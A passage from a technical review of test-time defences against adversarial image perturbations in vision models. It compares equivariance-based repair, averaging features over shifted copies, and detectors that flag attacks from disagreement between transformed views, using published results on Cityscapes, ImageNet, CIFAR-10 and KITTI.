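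Lao and colleagues also measured how similar the second terms are across shifted copies. In a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, the average correlation between these terms was 0.09 at the first layer and between 0.21 and 0.41 in later ones. The correlations were low even though the attacker had computed the perturbation from all the copies.

For segmentation, the clearest early evidence concerns resizing. Arnab and colleagues attacked one network at 50%, 75% or 100% of full image size, then tested each attack at all three sizes. These are the percentages of the clean score that the network kept under an iterative attack with ε = 8/255:

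| Size attacked | Tested at 50% | Tested at 75% | Tested at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| 75% | 92.0 | 17.9 | 79.0 |
| 100% | 96.9 | 89.9 | 15.5 |

The iterative perturbation did severe damage at the size it was made for but was mostly harmless at the others. A single-step attack transferred better, leaving 58% to 94% of the clean score at the other sizes. So whether an attack breaks the agreement depends on both the attack and the transformation. When the researchers computed the iterative perturbation from all three sizes together, the network kept only 17% to 20% of its clean score at each size.

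### One type of transformation at a time

Mao and colleagues repeated their repair on the ordinary Cityscapes model with one type of transformation at a time. These are the mIoU scores under attack:

| Transformation | Invariance | Equivariance | Lead of equivariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | 9.90 | 26.00 | 16.10 |
| Flip | 9.56 | 20.50 | 10.94 |
| Rotation up to 15 degrees | 9.75 | 17.03 | 7.28 |
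| Rotation of 90 degrees or more | 9.60 | 8.61 | −0.99 |

The attack used in this experiment is not specified. If it was PGD, resizing alone provides about 84% of the gain from all eight transformations, the flip alone 65%, and small rotations alone 53%. These shares add up to about twice the full gain, so the three types largely correct the same errors. A defender with limited computing time could start with resizing and lose fairly little.

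The choice of transformation hardly affects pooled invariance, with all four scores within 0.34 points of each other. Pooling may discard most of the difference between a flip and a resize. Combining different transformations does improve invariance, and using all eight together gave 14.49 under PGD.

Large rotations are the only case in which equivariance does worse than invariance. Mao and colleagues say this is because segmentation models are not equivariant to large rotations even on clean images. A model trained on upright street scenes may not recognise a road running up the side of the picture. The search then pulls the original image's features towards those of a rotated copy that the model has mislabelled. Large rotations also leave less of the image to compare. The Cityscapes images here are 680 by 340 pixels, so after a quarter turn within the same frame, only the central square,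 half of the image, appears in both views.

Even so, the score of 8.61 is well above the 1.47 obtained with random noise under PGD. The constraint must therefore provide some useful direction.

Resizing may rank first partly because it can remove some of the perturbation. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the values 120, 121, 122 and 123, and an attacker adds 4, −4, 4 and −4, giving 124, 117, 126 and 119. If the defender halves the image by averaging pairs, both the clean and the attacked rows become 120.5 and 122.5, so the perturbation is gone. A flip would reverse the order of the changes but not reduce their size. Real perturbations don't alternate so neatly, and enlarging an image doesn't cancel them, so this can explain only part of the advantage.

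The number of copies may also explain part of the difference. The full set contains four resizings but only one flip, and Mao and colleagues don't say whether they kept these numbers when they tested each type alone. If they did, a fairer test would compare one resizing with one flip. They also report the equivariance score only for all eight transformations together. Clean and attacked scores for each transformation would show whether the transformations whose scores drop most under attack also restore the most accuracy.

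### Small rotations and brightness in 2018

Researchers had noticed that adversarial perturbations are fragile well before anyone based a repair on that fragility. In *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018) attacked an image classifier so that it labelled a photograph of a Labrador as a tennis ball, with 75.65% confidence. Rotating the attacked image by one degree in either direction, or magnifying it, restored the label "Labrador retriever". Cropping one row of pixels left the false label in place but cut its confidence to 50.25%.

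By contrast, the classifier still labelled the image a tennis ball after a 50% increase in brightness, with a slightly higher confidence of 76.42%. The label changed only after a 100% increase, and then to "golden retriever", which is the wrong breed. A transformation can therefore prevent the attacker's intended output without restoring the correct one.

These single example images show that such reversals happen, but not how often. They still raise doubts about colour changes, which Mao and colleagues included in their set of eight transformations but didn't test alone. A model's output may stay very consistent under a moderate change in brightness, but if the attack also survives that change, comparing the outputs is of little use to the defender.

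Arnab and colleagues had more encouraging results on PASCAL VOC. Altering the colours of attacked images recovered a substantial part of the segmentation score, while similar changes to clean images lowered it by at most about 2%. However, they changed each pixel by its own random amount, which also scrambles the perturbation, whereas brightening a whole image evenly leaves the perturbation's pattern intact. It is therefore unknown how much the colour change contributes to equivariance repair.

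### Shifts against rotations

Lao and colleagues' feature-averaging defence depends on the same two conditions, but it mainly uses shifts, which Mao and colleagues didn't use. Lao and colleagues compared shifts with rotations on ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, using ImageNet photographs attacked with PGD.

At level d, the defender uses every whole-pixel shift of up to d pixels horizontally and vertically, which makes 9, 25 or 49 copies for levels 1 to 3. For rotations, a higher level presumably means a wider range of angles, which the researchers don't list. With ε = 4/255, the undefended classifier was right 9.45% of the time, and the defended one scored as follows:

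| Level | Accuracy with shifts (%) | Accuracy with rotations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.54 | 20.84 |
| 2 | 21.02 | 19.55 |
| 3 | 22.04 | 15.61 |

At the smallest range, rotations help slightly more than shifts, but as the range grows, rotations help less and shifts help more. The same pattern appears at all four attack strengths tested, from 1/255 to 8/255. This also fits the Cityscapes result, where small rotations helped much more than large ones, although the tasks and defences differ.

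To find out why, Lao and colleagues compared the features of the original image with the aligned features of shifted and rotated copies. They did this after each of ResNet-50's four residual blocks, the groups of layers that make up most of the network. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect alignment:

| Residual block | Correlation with shifts | Correlation with rotations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
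| 2 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

Rotated features align less well at every block, and cosine similarity gives the same ranking. Lao and colleagues suggest two causes, which they say are hard to separate:

- A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position, so shifting its input shifts its output. It doesn't apply them at every angle, so a filter that responds to vertical edges may miss the same edges once they tilt.
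- Most rotations require interpolation, which blurs the image and can add false patterns before the network sees it. Whole-pixel shifts avoid this.

Two experiments could separate the effect of interpolation from that of the network. Quarter turns of a square image need no interpolation, so any misalignment they cause must come from the network. Half-pixel shifts do need interpolation, but convolution handles shifts well, so testing them would isolate the effect of interpolation. Lao and colleagues also suggest more accurate ways to rotate an image. If these closed most of the gap, interpolation would be the main cause.

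Interpolation may also help the defence by blurring the perturbation. This could explain why rotations did slightly better than shifts at level 1, where the angles were presumably small enough for the features to stay well aligned. At higher levels, the loss of alignment would outweigh this benefit. A rotation moves pixels near the edge much further than those near the centre. One degree moves the edge of a 224-pixel image by about 2 pixels, so a rotation range of several degrees disturbs the image more than a 3-pixel shift. It would be fairer to compare rotations and shifts at the same typical displacement.

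#### Good alignment isn't enough

Better alignment doesn't always mean a better defence. When Lao and colleagues varied the layer at which they averaged shifted copies, accuracy under the ε = 4/255 attack was highest after block 2 (25.90%), where alignment was worst. It was 23.39% after block 1 and 22.73% after block 3.

They suggest that deeper features are less equivariant, but their measurements show better alignment in blocks 3 and 4 than in block 2. This may be partly because the deeper feature maps are coarser. In block 4 of ResNet-50, neighbouring positions are 32 image pixels apart, so a 3-pixel shift moves the content by less than a tenth of one position, and the features hardly change. The alignment figures cover only the first condition. An attack's effect may agree less between copies in block 2 than in block 3, which would make up for block 2's poorer alignment.

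Convolution isn't essential either. Lao and colleagues tested shifts on MLP-Mixer, which lacks convolution's built-in equivariance across the whole image, using small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Under PGD with ε = 4/255, the shifts raised accuracy from 0.01% to 72.30%. They conclude that equivariance helps their defence but isn't required. However, a network can also learn to tolerate small shifts during training, so this result doesn't show that a defence would work if the first condition were not met at all.

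### When a network is exactly equivariant

More equivariance is useful only up to a point. Suppose a network is exactly equivariant to a transformation g for every possible input. An attacked image xₐ is also an input, so

g⁻¹(F(g(xₐ))) = F(xₐ).

If a model is exactly equivariant to a transformation g, transforming the image before running the model gives the same result as transforming the model's output, even when that output is wrong. The cosine similarity between the two results is 1 whatever the defender adds to the image, so its gradient is zero everywhere. In the equivariance score, g therefore contributes only a constant and gives the repair no direction. If the defender used only such transformations, the search would be guided only by its own random noise. An attack detector that relied on g would find no difference between the two results.

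The best transformations lie between large rotations, which the model gets wrong even on clean images, and transformations that it handles perfectly on every image, attacked or not.

A defender can accidentally make flips useless for repair by averaging the model's output for an image with the aligned output for its mirror image. This average is exactly equivariant to flips, so a repair that uses it must rely on other transformations.

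In *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026) trained an ImageNet classifier that is almost exactly invariant to cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image re-enter on the other. Its accuracy was 71.1% with or without random cyclic shifts, whereas an ordinary version's accuracy fell from 70.5% to 68.8%. Comparing this classifier's outputs under cyclic shifts would therefore reveal almost nothing about an attack.

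Ordinary shifts might still reveal something, because they leave an empty strip at the edge instead of wrapping the image around. Michaeli and colleagues note that natural images don't have this cyclic symmetry. When they let their classifier keep some information about position, its accuracy on unshifted images rose slightly, to 71.4%, but it was no longer resistant to shifts.

### Equivariance in the architecture

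Some researchers build equivariance into the network and hope that the network itself will resist attacks. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, did this for classifiers. In their fully equivariant version, every convolutional layer applies its filters in four orientations, a quarter turn apart. They trained it without attacked images and tested it on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy under attack was as follows, with ε as a fraction of the colour range:

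| ε | One-step attack (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 73.01 | 64.96 |
| 0.03 | 67.09 | 52.37 |
| 0.05 | 60.23 | 37.80 |
| 0.10 | 44.93 | 12.46 |

An ordinary network with adversarial training did somewhat better under PGD, with 67.0% at ε = 0.01 and 42.1% at ε = 0.05. The figures need a stronger test, because coming this close without any attacked images in training would be remarkable. Lao and colleagues report that a standard adversarially trained network kept only 48.22% on the same dataset under 20-step PGD with ε = 8/255 (about 0.031). Wang and colleagues report 52.37% at nearly the same bound without adversarial training. Their attack may have been weaker, or they may have measured ε on a different scale. They acknowledge that they tested only small datasets and common attacks.

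Their theory also gives little reason to expect resistance to pixel changes. It shows that an equivariant network is equally sensitive at an image and at its rotated copies, so an attack on the original has an exact counterpart for each copy, with the perturbation rotated to match. Most adversarial perturbations don't resemble a rotation of the image, and according to the proof, equivariance doesn't constrain how the network's gradient varies in those other directions.

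Results for partly equivariant networks are also mixed. Wang and colleagues combined attacks with noise, blur and other corruptions. At ε = 0.01, the ordinary network averaged 7.28%, and adding a rotation-equivariant branch raised this to 13.59%. Adding a scale-equivariant branch as well lowered it to 2.95%, although that combination did best on uncorrupted images.

Quarter turns would be useless for test-time repair of a network like the fully equivariant one, but smaller rotations, flips and resizings could still help. Aligning the network's internal features would also take more care, because a quarter turn moves each feature to a new position and reorders the four orientations. Unless the defender undoes both changes, the features would seem to disagree even on clean images.

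### Equivariance through training

Developers can also train a model on transformed images, but this may weaken it against pixel attacks. In *Can we have it all?*, Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2021) proved a trade-off between robustness to transformations and robustness to pixel attacks in a simple statistical setting. In their experiments, equivariant networks trained on larger transformations handled transformed images better but resisted adversarial perturbations less. Adversarial training with larger perturbations also made networks worse at handling transformed images. Introducing both transformations and perturbations gradually during training improved both kinds of robustness.

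This doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, who changed the architecture rather than the size of the transformations in the training data. The trade-off between accuracy and tolerance of rotations and shifts also doesn't always occur. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, trained classifiers to give consistent answers under the most damaging spatial transformations. On CIFAR-10, this achieved a 20% relative reduction in errors on such images. On a dataset of house numbers, training for spatial robustness also improved accuracy on ordinary test images.

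Training on more rotations therefore won't necessarily make test-time repair work better. It should improve alignment on clean images, but it could also make the model easier to attack, or make its outputs agree across views of an attacked image. One could test this by training copies of a segmentation model on rotations of up to 0, 15, 45 and 90 degrees, then repairing attacked images using large rotations only. If the two conditions explain the Cityscapes results, the repair should recover more accuracy as the model learns to handle those rotations, then less if the model comes close to exact equivariance.

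## Averaging aligned predictions and features

A defender can run the model on transformed copies of the image and use the results directly, instead of searching for a repair. This requires no gradients, and the simplest form uses only one copy.

### One random resize

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed the one-copy version for ImageNet classifiers. The defender resizes a 299 by 299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame filled with zeros. An image resized to 310 pixels leaves 21 spare pixels in each direction, so it can go in 22 × 22 = 484 positions. The 32 possible sizes together allow 12,528 patterns. The model runs only once, on about 23% more pixels than in the original image.

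The researchers tested four networks on 5,000 images that all four classified correctly. Two iterative attacks, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, reduced accuracy to below 1%, and the random resize restored it to at least 96.9%. On clean images, the resize lowered accuracy from 100% to between 97.3% and 99.3%. However, the attacks did not account for the defence, and DeepFool looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, so weakening that change slightly can be enough to restore the correct one. The defence did less well against the one-step fast gradient sign attack, raising one network's accuracy from 33.0% to only 52.4% at a bound of 10 colour levels. Arnab and colleagues point out that the method relies on networks' sensitivity to scale, and that perturbations computed at several scales defeat it.

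A classifier's label needs no further processing, but a segmentation model's label map would use the coordinates of the resized and padded image. Suppose the defender resizes an image from 299 to 310 pixels and adds 12 columns of padding on the left. A car at column 150 moves to about column 168, because 150 × 310/299 + 12 ≈ 167.5. The defender must crop the padding from the label map and shrink the rest back to 299 pixels. Without this alignment, even a perfect prediction would be off by about 18 columns at the car.

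### Averaging the outputs

A single copy can also be wrong, so a defender may prefer to combine several. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2021) averaged a classifier's scores over the original image, its mirror image and a few crops. To make each crop, they added a 4-pixel border to the image and cut out a window of the original size, which shifts the image by up to 4 pixels along each axis. There are 9 × 9 = 81 possible windows.

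The attacks took the whole ensemble into account, and the gains were small but consistent. Across seven adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, averaging raised accuracy under attack by a mean of 2.04 points and changed accuracy on clean images by less than 0.3 points. For one of the classifiers, TRADES, adding only the mirror image gave a gain of 1.70 points, adding one to four crops without a flip gave at most 0.52, and the best combination gave 2.38.

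The transformation has to suit the model. When Pérez and colleagues trained a version of TRADES without crops and averaged over crops at test time, accuracy under attack fell from 48.64% to between 41.39% and 47.04%. Averaging over blurred copies also made the original TRADES model worse, by 2.9 to 7.4 points.

For segmentation, the defender aligns the outputs before averaging the class probabilities at each pixel. Suppose a pixel shows part of a car, and the model predicts 10% car and 90% road for it in the attacked image, but 70% and 80% car in two transformed copies. The average for car is 53%, so the pixel is labelled correctly. Using only the most confident prediction would label it road.

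DeepLab v2, the network in Arnab and colleagues' resizing experiment, enlarges its outputs for three image sizes to a common resolution and keeps the most confident prediction at each pixel. After an iterative attack computed at full size only, this combined network kept 91.9% of its clean score, compared with 15.5% for the full-size branch alone. After an attack on all three sizes together, the combined network kept 21.5%. Averaging the predictions gave similar results. A network trained at only one size showed the same pattern, so the benefit doesn't depend on training with several sizes.

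### Shifting, encoding and shifting back

Lao and colleagues average feature maps instead of final outputs. If φ is the part of the network before the chosen layer, the averaged feature map is

φ̂(x) = (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ⁻¹( φ( gᵢ(x) ) ).

The defender

1. shifts the image by every whole number of pixels from −d to d, both horizontally and vertically;
2. runs each shifted copy through φ;
3. shifts each feature map back by the matching distance;
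4. averages the maps position by position;
5. runs the rest of the network once on the average.

There are 2d + 1 possible shifts in each direction, including no shift, so the number of copies is

N = (2d + 1)².

Setting d = 3 gives 49 copies. The shifts leave gaps at the edges, which Lao and colleagues fill with zeros. When they tried five other ways of handling the edges on a CIFAR-10 classifier, accuracy under attack varied by less than one point.

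This method differs from blurring because it shifts the copies back before averaging them. For example, averaging the row 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 with copies shifted one place left and right smears its sharp edge, so the middle of the row becomes 0, 3, 6, 9. If the defender first shifts each copy back, all three edges line up and the average stays sharp.

Lao and colleagues call their method stochastic resonance, after a technique for recovering detail too fine for a measuring device. For example, a device that rounds to the nearest whole number always reads a signal of 0.3 as 0. Adding random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 before each reading makes the device read 1 about 30% of the time, so the average of many readings approaches 0.3. In the defence, image shifts replace the noise. A network's feature map is coarser than its input, so moving the image by a pixel or two changes which pixels contribute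 to each feature.

#### Features or outputs

Lao and colleagues describe output averaging as a special case of their feature-averaging method, with the average taken at the last layer. On an adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifier, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 48.22% with no defence, 53.00% with Pérez and colleagues' method and 56.08% with feature averaging.

This comparison provides little evidence on whether averaging features works better than averaging outputs. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Lao and colleagues average features just before the final linear layer. After that point, a standard ResNet-18 only pools the features over all positions and takes weighted sums, so averaging before or after those operations gives the same class scores. The pooling also makes alignment nearly irrelevant, as in pooled invariance. The 3-point advantage therefore probably comes from the number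 and choice of copies.

Averaging features and averaging predictions give meaningfully different results when more of the network follows the average. In the ResNet-50 experiments described earlier, averaging after the second block worked better than averaging later. Lao and colleagues also compared the two approaches on optical flow, the task of estimating how far each pixel moves between two video frames. Averaging features in the image encoder reduced errors much more than averaging the estimated motions. One possible reason is that a matching error can be very large. If two copies give a motion of 2 pixels and a third gives 20, the average is 8, which is far from all three. Averaging the features may prevent the bad match.

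### How much error should remain

Lao and colleagues argue that averaging N copies can shrink the error from an attack by a factor of √N. Let vᵢ be the change that the perturbation causes in the i-th aligned feature map. The expected squared size of the averaged change is

E‖(1/N) Σᵢ vᵢ‖² = (1/N²) [ Σᵢ E‖vᵢ‖² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ E⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ ].

The first sum contains the squared size of each error. The second contains the inner product of every pair of different errors, which is positive if the errors tend to point the same way. If the errors are uncorrelated, the second sum is zero. If each error also has typical size s, the first sum is Ns², and dividing by N² gives s²/N. The typical size of the averaged error is the square root of that, s/√N. With 49 copies, about 14% of the original error would remain.

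But the errors all come from the same perturbation, so they are unlikely to be uncorrelated. If every pair has correlation ρ, each of the N(N − 1) inner products is ρs², and the fraction of the error that remains is

√( ρ + (1 − ρ)/N ).

In the vision transformer described earlier, the correlation averaged 0.09 at the first layer and was typically about 0.37 in the middle ones. These are the fractions that would remain:

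| Copies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.09 | ρ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 49 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

At a correlation of 0.37, going from 9 copies to 49 hardly reduces the error, and no number of copies could remove more than about 39% of it. The 1/√N rule needs the second sum to be small compared with the first, but with 49 copies at this correlation it is about 18 times as large. The correlation would have to be well below 0.02, so it isn't enough that the measured correlations are far from 1, which Lao and colleagues cite as support for their assumption. They do acknowledge that confirming the rule would require comparing the two sums directly.

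The 'size of the remaining error determines which labels recover. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 point at some pixel, and an attack lowers that lead by 3, to −2. If 0.14 of the change remains after averaging, the lead is about 0.6 and the label is correct again. If 0.62 remains, the lead is about −0.9 and the label is still wrong.

These correlations come from an attack that targeted all the shifts together. A perturbation made for the unshifted image alone should have less consistent effects across copies. It should also affect most shifted copies less than the original, so the defence should do better than the assumption of equal-sized errors implies.

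Another measurement comes closer to the 1/√N rule. Lao and colleagues measured the distance between the features of clean and attacked images in DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels:

| Largest shift d | Copies | Distance | Fraction remaining | 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 12.30 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 5.29 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 25 | 3.50 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 49 | 2.64 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
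| 4 | 81 | 2.12 | 0.17 | 0.11 |

The distance keeps falling as d grows, which would not happen if the correlation were fixed at 0.37. Larger shifts may add copies whose errors are less correlated. Similarly, when Pérez and colleagues paired each of the 81 possible crops with the original image, accuracy under attack tended to rise as the crop moved towards the corners, though it dropped at the corners themselves. But the DINO distances may overstate the benefit of the defence. If imperfect alignment shrinks all the averaged features, clean and attacked features will move closer together even if they are no easier to tell apart from those of other classes.

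### Results on Cityscapes

Lao and colleagues tested feature averaging on Cityscapes with two attacks designed for dense outputs:

| Attack | ε | mIoU, no defence | mIoU, feature averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 4/255 | 17.16 | 27.38 |
| SegPGD | 4/255 | 0.47 | 9.06 |
| SegPGD | 8/255 | 0.40 | 2.30 |

At ε = 4/255, averaging adds 10.2 points under CosPGD and 8.6 under SegPGD. But an mIoU of 9.06 is still too low for most uses, and doubling the bound removes most of the gain. The undefended scores under SegPGD are almost the same at both bounds because the smaller perturbation already makes almost every label wrong. The larger one probably pushes the features further past the point where the labels change, so the error left after averaging is still large enough to keep the labels wrong.

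The researchers don't name the segmentation network or give its score on clean images. Readers therefore can't tell what share of the lost accuracy the defence restored, or whether averaging blurs thin objects such as poles when there is no attack.

### Stereo matching, optical flow and depth

In stereo matching, a model compares photographs from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each pixel's disparity, the horizontal distance between its positions in the two images. Nearby objects have larger disparities, so disparity can be converted into depth. Shifting only one photograph would change the disparities. Lao and colleagues avoid this by shifting each photograph's features back before the network matches them.

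They attacked PSMNet, a stereo network, on street scenes from the KITTI dataset. The table shows the mean error in pixels and the share of pixels the benchmark counts as wrong, under an iterative attack. The defence uses d = 2, and ε is a fraction of the full colour range:

| ε | Mean error, no defence | Mean error, averaging | Wrong pixels, no defence (%) | Wrong pixels, averaging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
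| 0.002 | 6.83 | 3.76 | 39.24 | 28.44 |
| 0.005 | 63.97 | 17.98 | 85.31 | 71.09 |
| 0.01 | 131.66 | 44.77 | 98.64 | 89.24 |
| 0.02 | 161.70 | 77.59 | 99.99 | 96.14 |

The paper's headline 71.9% reduction in error comes from the second row, where the mean error falls from 63.97 to 17.98 pixels, but 71% of pixels in that row are still wrong. Averaging removes many of the very large errors that dominate the mean, but brings far fewer pixels within the accepted margin. The bound of 0.005 is only about 1.3 colour levels, a third of the smaller bound on Cityscapes.

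Randomized smoothing, which combines a model's results for many copies of the image with random noise added, does better than averaging shifted copies in this setting, lowering the mean error by about 83% to 11.06 pixels. The headline result therefore doesn't show that shifting and aligning copies works better than adding simple noise. Smoothing the features directly left the error almost unchanged at 63.86 pixels, so blurring alone doesn't explain the gain from averaging shifted copies.

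For optical flow, the researchers used the RAFT network on DAVIS videos and perturbed the first of each pair of frames by up to 10 colour levels. They report that the defence recovered up to 29.2% of the lost accuracy. Where the true motion is unknown, they treat the model's estimate for the unattacked frames as correct, so the score measures how close the defence comes to the model's original output, including any mistakes.

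The depth experiment uses 648 indoor photographs from the NYU-V2 dataset and a ten-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. The defender averages features from DINOv2, a successor to DINO, and passes the average to a linear layer that predicts the distance at each pixel. The same defence can be used for all these tasks because it acts on the encoder and leaves the task-specific part of the network unchanged.

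### Clean accuracy, time and memory

Feature averaging barely affects classifiers on clean images. At d = 3, a vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 74.90% to 75.16%, and a ResNet-50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 93.26% to 93.64%. Two adversarially trained ResNet-18 classifiers lost 0.09 and 0.37 points. Lao and colleagues also cite good clean-image performance in optical flow and depth estimation as evidence that averaging keeps fine detail. Classification is a weak test of whether detail is kept, because a classifier can label an object correctly without locating its outline precisely.

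They measured the cost for a ResNet-50 on images of 224 by 224 pixels:

| Largest shift d | Passes | Total time (s) | Network time (s) | Memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.095 | 0.007 | 158 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.114 | 0.010 | 225 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.133 | 0.019 | 384 |
| 3 | 49 | 0.158 | 0.028 | 650 |

Running the network forty-nine times takes only four times as long as running it once, because a graphics card can process many small images in parallel. Much of the rest of the processing time is spent on shifting and interpolating, which the researchers expect to speed up with better code.

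Running time would probably rise faster for segmentation. A full Cityscapes image has about 42 times as many pixels as these test images, so a single copy may already use most of the GPU's processing capacity, and the time could grow almost in proportion to the number of passes. If the extra memory grew with the number of pixels, 49 copies would need about 20 GB more than one. The defender could process them in smaller batches, which saves memory but takes longer.

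A defender can also reduce computation by using fewer shifts or averaging at an earlier layer, since only the layers before the average run more than once. The accuracy lost by using fewer shifts depends on the network. Under PGD with ε = 4/255, 9 shifted copies gave the ResNet-50 about 80% of the accuracy gain from 49. For the vision transformer, 9 copies gave only about half of the gain, with accuracy rising from 12.25% with no defence to 27.85% with 9 copies and 42.52% with 49.

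### Averaging compared with repair

Feature averaging is much cheaper than the equivariance repair, although the published measurements use different networks, images and graphics cards:

| | Equivariance repair | Feature averaging, d = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Work per image | About 180 passes, plus gradients | 49 passes, no gradients |
| Time added | 1.64 s | 0.06 s |
| Memory, undefended to defended | 0.39 to 10.36 GB | 0.16 to 0.65 GB |
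| Size of test images | 400 × 400 | 224 × 224 |
| Effect on clean images | Ordinary dense models lose 11 to 20 points | Classifiers change by a few tenths of a point |

Computing gradients accounts for much of the difference in memory use, because the defender has to keep every layer's intermediate results for all nine versions of the image. An ordinary pass can discard each layer's results once the next layer has used them. Averaging also has fewer settings, since the defender must choose d and a layer but doesn't need a repair bound, a step size or an estimate of the attacker's ε.

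On Cityscapes at ε = 4/255, the repair gained about 29 points of mIoU under PGD, far more than averaging gained under CosPGD or SegPGD. But Mao and colleagues used a known network, shrunken images and plain PGD, which is less efficient than SegPGD against segmentation models, so the repair might do worse against SegPGD, and averaging might do better against PGD. A fair comparison would run both defences on one network with the same attacks, and report clean mIoU and computing time for each. It should also include averaging over flips and resizings, which the main version of feature averaging doesn't use.

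### The claim to be first

The equivariance repair that Mao and colleagues presented in 2023 already defended segmentation models at test time, although Lao and colleagues say in their conclusion that they are the first to introduce test-time defence to dense prediction. Arnab and colleagues had also tested input transformations on segmentation models by 2017, but their aim was to evaluate robustness.

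The abstract makes the narrower claim that this is the first generic test-time defence for dense tasks "including stereo matching and optical flow". If "generic" means only that one method works across tasks and models without training, the 2023 repair by Mao and colleagues could reasonably be called generic too, though they tested it only on segmentation and classification. Lao and colleagues do appear to be the first to use one such defence for segmentation, stereo matching, optical flow and depth. For optical flow, the claim holds only if patch attacks are excluded, because a 2024 study by Scheurer and colleagues had already evaluated defences that detect and remove adversarial patches.

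## Detecting an attack from disagreement between views

An attack detector compares a model's outputs for several transformed copies of an image and flags the image if their disagreement exceeds a threshold. Averaging the outputs would discard this disagreement. Detection takes no search and leaves the image unchanged.

Researchers usually score detectors by AUC or AUROC, two names for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen attacked image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Perfect ranking gives 100% and guessing gives 50%. AUC covers all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a particular threshold will cause.

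### Comparing overlapping crops

Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation*, built a detector from overlapping crops of the same image. The defender

1. cuts a patch of 512 by 512 pixels from a random position;
2. cuts a second patch of the same size, 32 to 64 pixels further right and 32 to 64 pixels further down;
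3. segments each patch separately;
4. computes the mIoU between the two sets of labels in the region that both patches cover;
5. repeats this for K random pairs and averages the results;
6. flags the image if the average falls below a threshold.

The mIoU here compares two predictions, so the defender doesn't need the correct labels. Suppose the shared region has 100 pixels. In one patch the model labels 80 of them road and 20 car, and in the other it labels 70 road and 30 car, including the same 20. The IoU is 70/80 for road and 20/30 for car, so the mIoU is about 77%.

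Moving the crop shifts the scene within the patch, and aligning the region the patches share undoes the shift. Unlike the shifts used in feature averaging, this leaves no empty strip at the edge, because other parts of the scene fill it. The shared region takes up 77% to 88% of each patch, so most of the context stays the same. Clean images still produce some disagreement, mainly along object boundaries.

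For Cityscapes, the researchers set the threshold at the lowest mIoU they measured on clean images. For BDD100K, a set of driving videos, they chose a threshold that at least 95% of clean images pass. They tested two segmentation networks against the DAG and Houdini attacks, whose target outputs included a picture of Hello Kitty, a single colour, and a street without cars.

The detection AUC for Houdini attacks on Cityscapes was 92% to 97% with one pair of patches and 100% with five pairs. On BDD100K, the AUC across both attacks was 95% to 100% with one pair and 99% to 100% with fifty pairs.

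These targets replace the whole label map, which makes the attack easy to notice. A perturbation that removes one pedestrian would be a harder test. Xiao and colleagues define mIoU as an average over only the classes that appear in both sets of labels. If the only pedestrian disappears from one set, the pedestrian class drops out of the average and the score hardly falls.

The researchers also attacked their own test. At each step, their attacker pushed the whole image and K random patches towards the target, using the same K as the defender. The attacker could run for about 300 steps, three times the usual number, and change pixel values by up to 15 colour levels (root mean square). The AUC stayed close to 100% on Cityscapes. On BDD100K, it was 93% to 100% for the main targets when fifty pairs were used.

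Xiao and colleagues attribute this resistance to the random choice of patches. A full-size Cityscapes image allows more than 600 million pairs of patches, too many for an attacker to try them all. However, the network responds almost identically to two patches a few pixels apart, and a perturbation that works on one will often work on the other. The attacker therefore has less to cover than the number of pairs suggests.

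### Blurring, flipping and changing brightness

Xiao and colleagues compared the patch test with what they call a scale test. The defender applies a Gaussian blur to the image, without resizing it, then segments the blurred copy and computes the mIoU between its labels and those for the original. Blurring leaves objects in place, so the outputs need no alignment. Against attackers who ignored the test, the scale test did nearly as well as the patch test, with an AUC of 88% to 100% on BDD100K.

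A defence-aware attack defeated the blur-based detector. Blurring is a convolution, so the attacker can add it to the network as an extra first layer and compute exact gradients through it. In several experiments, the AUC fell to 0%, meaning every attacked image looked more consistent than every clean one. A defender could also flag suspiciously consistent images, but an attacker who knew this could aim for an ordinary level of disagreement.

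For image classifiers, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019), in *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, compared the class probabilities for an image with those for one transformed copy. This is an invariance test. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ_c p_c · ln(p_c / q_c),

where p_c and q_c are the probabilities of class c for the original and the copy. With two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the original and 0.85 and 0.15 for the copy give D ≈ 0.01. If the copy's probabilities are 0.2 and 0.8, D is about 1.15.

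These are the AUROCs against an attacker who ignored the detector and would accept any wrong label:

| Transformation | CIFAR-10, basic network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | ImageNet |
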